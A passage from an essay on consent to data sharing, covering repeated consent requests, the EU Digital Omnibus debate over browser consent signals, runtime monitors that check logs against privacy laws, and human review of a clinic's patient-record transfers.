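The effect of defaults is better established. In the cookie experiments described earlier, preselected boxes greatly increased recorded acceptance, so treating silence as refusal should remove many agreements that nobody meant to give. But it also excludes people who would have agreed. If a third of the 36 willing patients never answer, the research company loses 12 records it could rightly have had.

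Treating silence as a no doesn't help much if the agent can keep asking. Suppose an unwilling patient has a 6.25 percent chance of signing the plain request each time, independently of earlier answers. Twelve monthly requests give a 54 percent chance of at least one signature (1 − 0.9375¹²). A four-month wait after each refusal limits the agent to three requests a year and lowers the chance to about 18 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk, since someone who has refused twice is likely to refuse again, but repeated requests clearly make it more likely that an unwilling patient will sign.

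### Letting the browser answer

The EU is considering a limit on repeated requests and a way to refuse in advance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and privacy law. Its Article 88b would have required websites to honour machine-readable consent choices sent by a visitor's browser. This would have let people choose once, in their own time, without facing each site's wording and buttons.

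The EU's board of national data protection regulators and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) strongly supported the aim of tackling consent fatigue and said that such technical means can help people make their choices effective.

Advertisers opposed the Commission's proposal to let people make their choice through a browser setting. IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* objects that separating the choice from the service removes context and a site's chance to explain that personalised advertising pays for free content. This is partly a fair point about informed consent, since a browser setting can't tell people what a particular site offers in return. The privacy group noyb replies that users could still have consented to specific websites and purposes under the proposal, according to CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie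 banners*.

National governments have since rejected the signals. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position member states agreed on 21 October 2026 deletes Article 88b. The position keeps a minimum wait before a site may ask again after a refusal, but shortens it from six months in an earlier version to four. It also lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, including measuring audiences. These exemptions could make the remaining requests easier to take seriously, though they would do so by treating some consent as unnecessary.

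None of this is law yet, so the proposed scheme has no results to learn from. Nineteen groups have asked the EU to restore Article 88b, with signals that bind each company for each purpose (Rijo, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the two sides then have to negotiate.

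Automated signals seem much better suited to refusing consent than to giving it. A person can refuse all tracking without knowing who is asking or why, because a refusal doesn't have to be informed to be effective. An automatic yes to every site has the same fault as a bundled form, because the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. The browser's default also matters, since a signal that the manufacturer has preset to "accept" is equivalent to a pre-ticked box.

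### Leaving some questions to people

Programs can check a long log far faster than people can. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, describes tests of a monitor that checked artificial logs against rules from two American privacy laws. On rules from the health privacy law HIPAA, the monitor ran up to 6.5 times faster when it kept summaries of past events instead of searching the whole log each time.

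One of their formulas comes from the financial privacy law. A bank may disclose a customer's private information to an outside company only if it has already notified the customer or does so within 30 days. The formula has an atom that is true when a message is a notice of disclosure. The monitor can check whether the bank sent such a message in time, but not whether the customer could understand it.

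Three of the same researchers had earlier developed an algorithm called *reduce* that copes with missing information more openly. It checks as much of a rule as the log can settle and returns the rest as a smaller formula. The clinic could use the same approach. Suppose its full rule is:

share → (within scope ∧ unrevoked ∧ informed ∧ competent ∧ uncoerced)

If the log shows that Ana withdrew her consent, the program can report a violation at once. If the log shows no problem with scope or revocation, the program refers the other three conditions to a person, who can talk to her.

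Interviewing all 40 patients who signed the plain request would take more than 13 hours at 20 minutes each, roughly the length of the structured competence interview described earlier. Interviewing a sample of ten would take a little over three hours. The clinic could interview every patient for transfers that would do serious harm if the consent were invalid, and use samples to watch for changes in all other transfers.

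Reviewers make mistakes, and even doctors often disagree about which patients are competent to consent. Reviewers therefore need written standards, and two of them should assess some cases independently. All reviewers should work for someone other than the clinic and be able to promise patients that what they say won't reach a manager.

Even a good reviewer will sometimes be unable to tell whether consent was valid. Her form should let her say so, because forcing a yes or no would add another unreliable entry to the log. What the agent does then depends on where the burden of proof lies. Since the clinic can't take back Ana's full record once the company has copied it, "can't tell" should mean that the agent doesn't send it.
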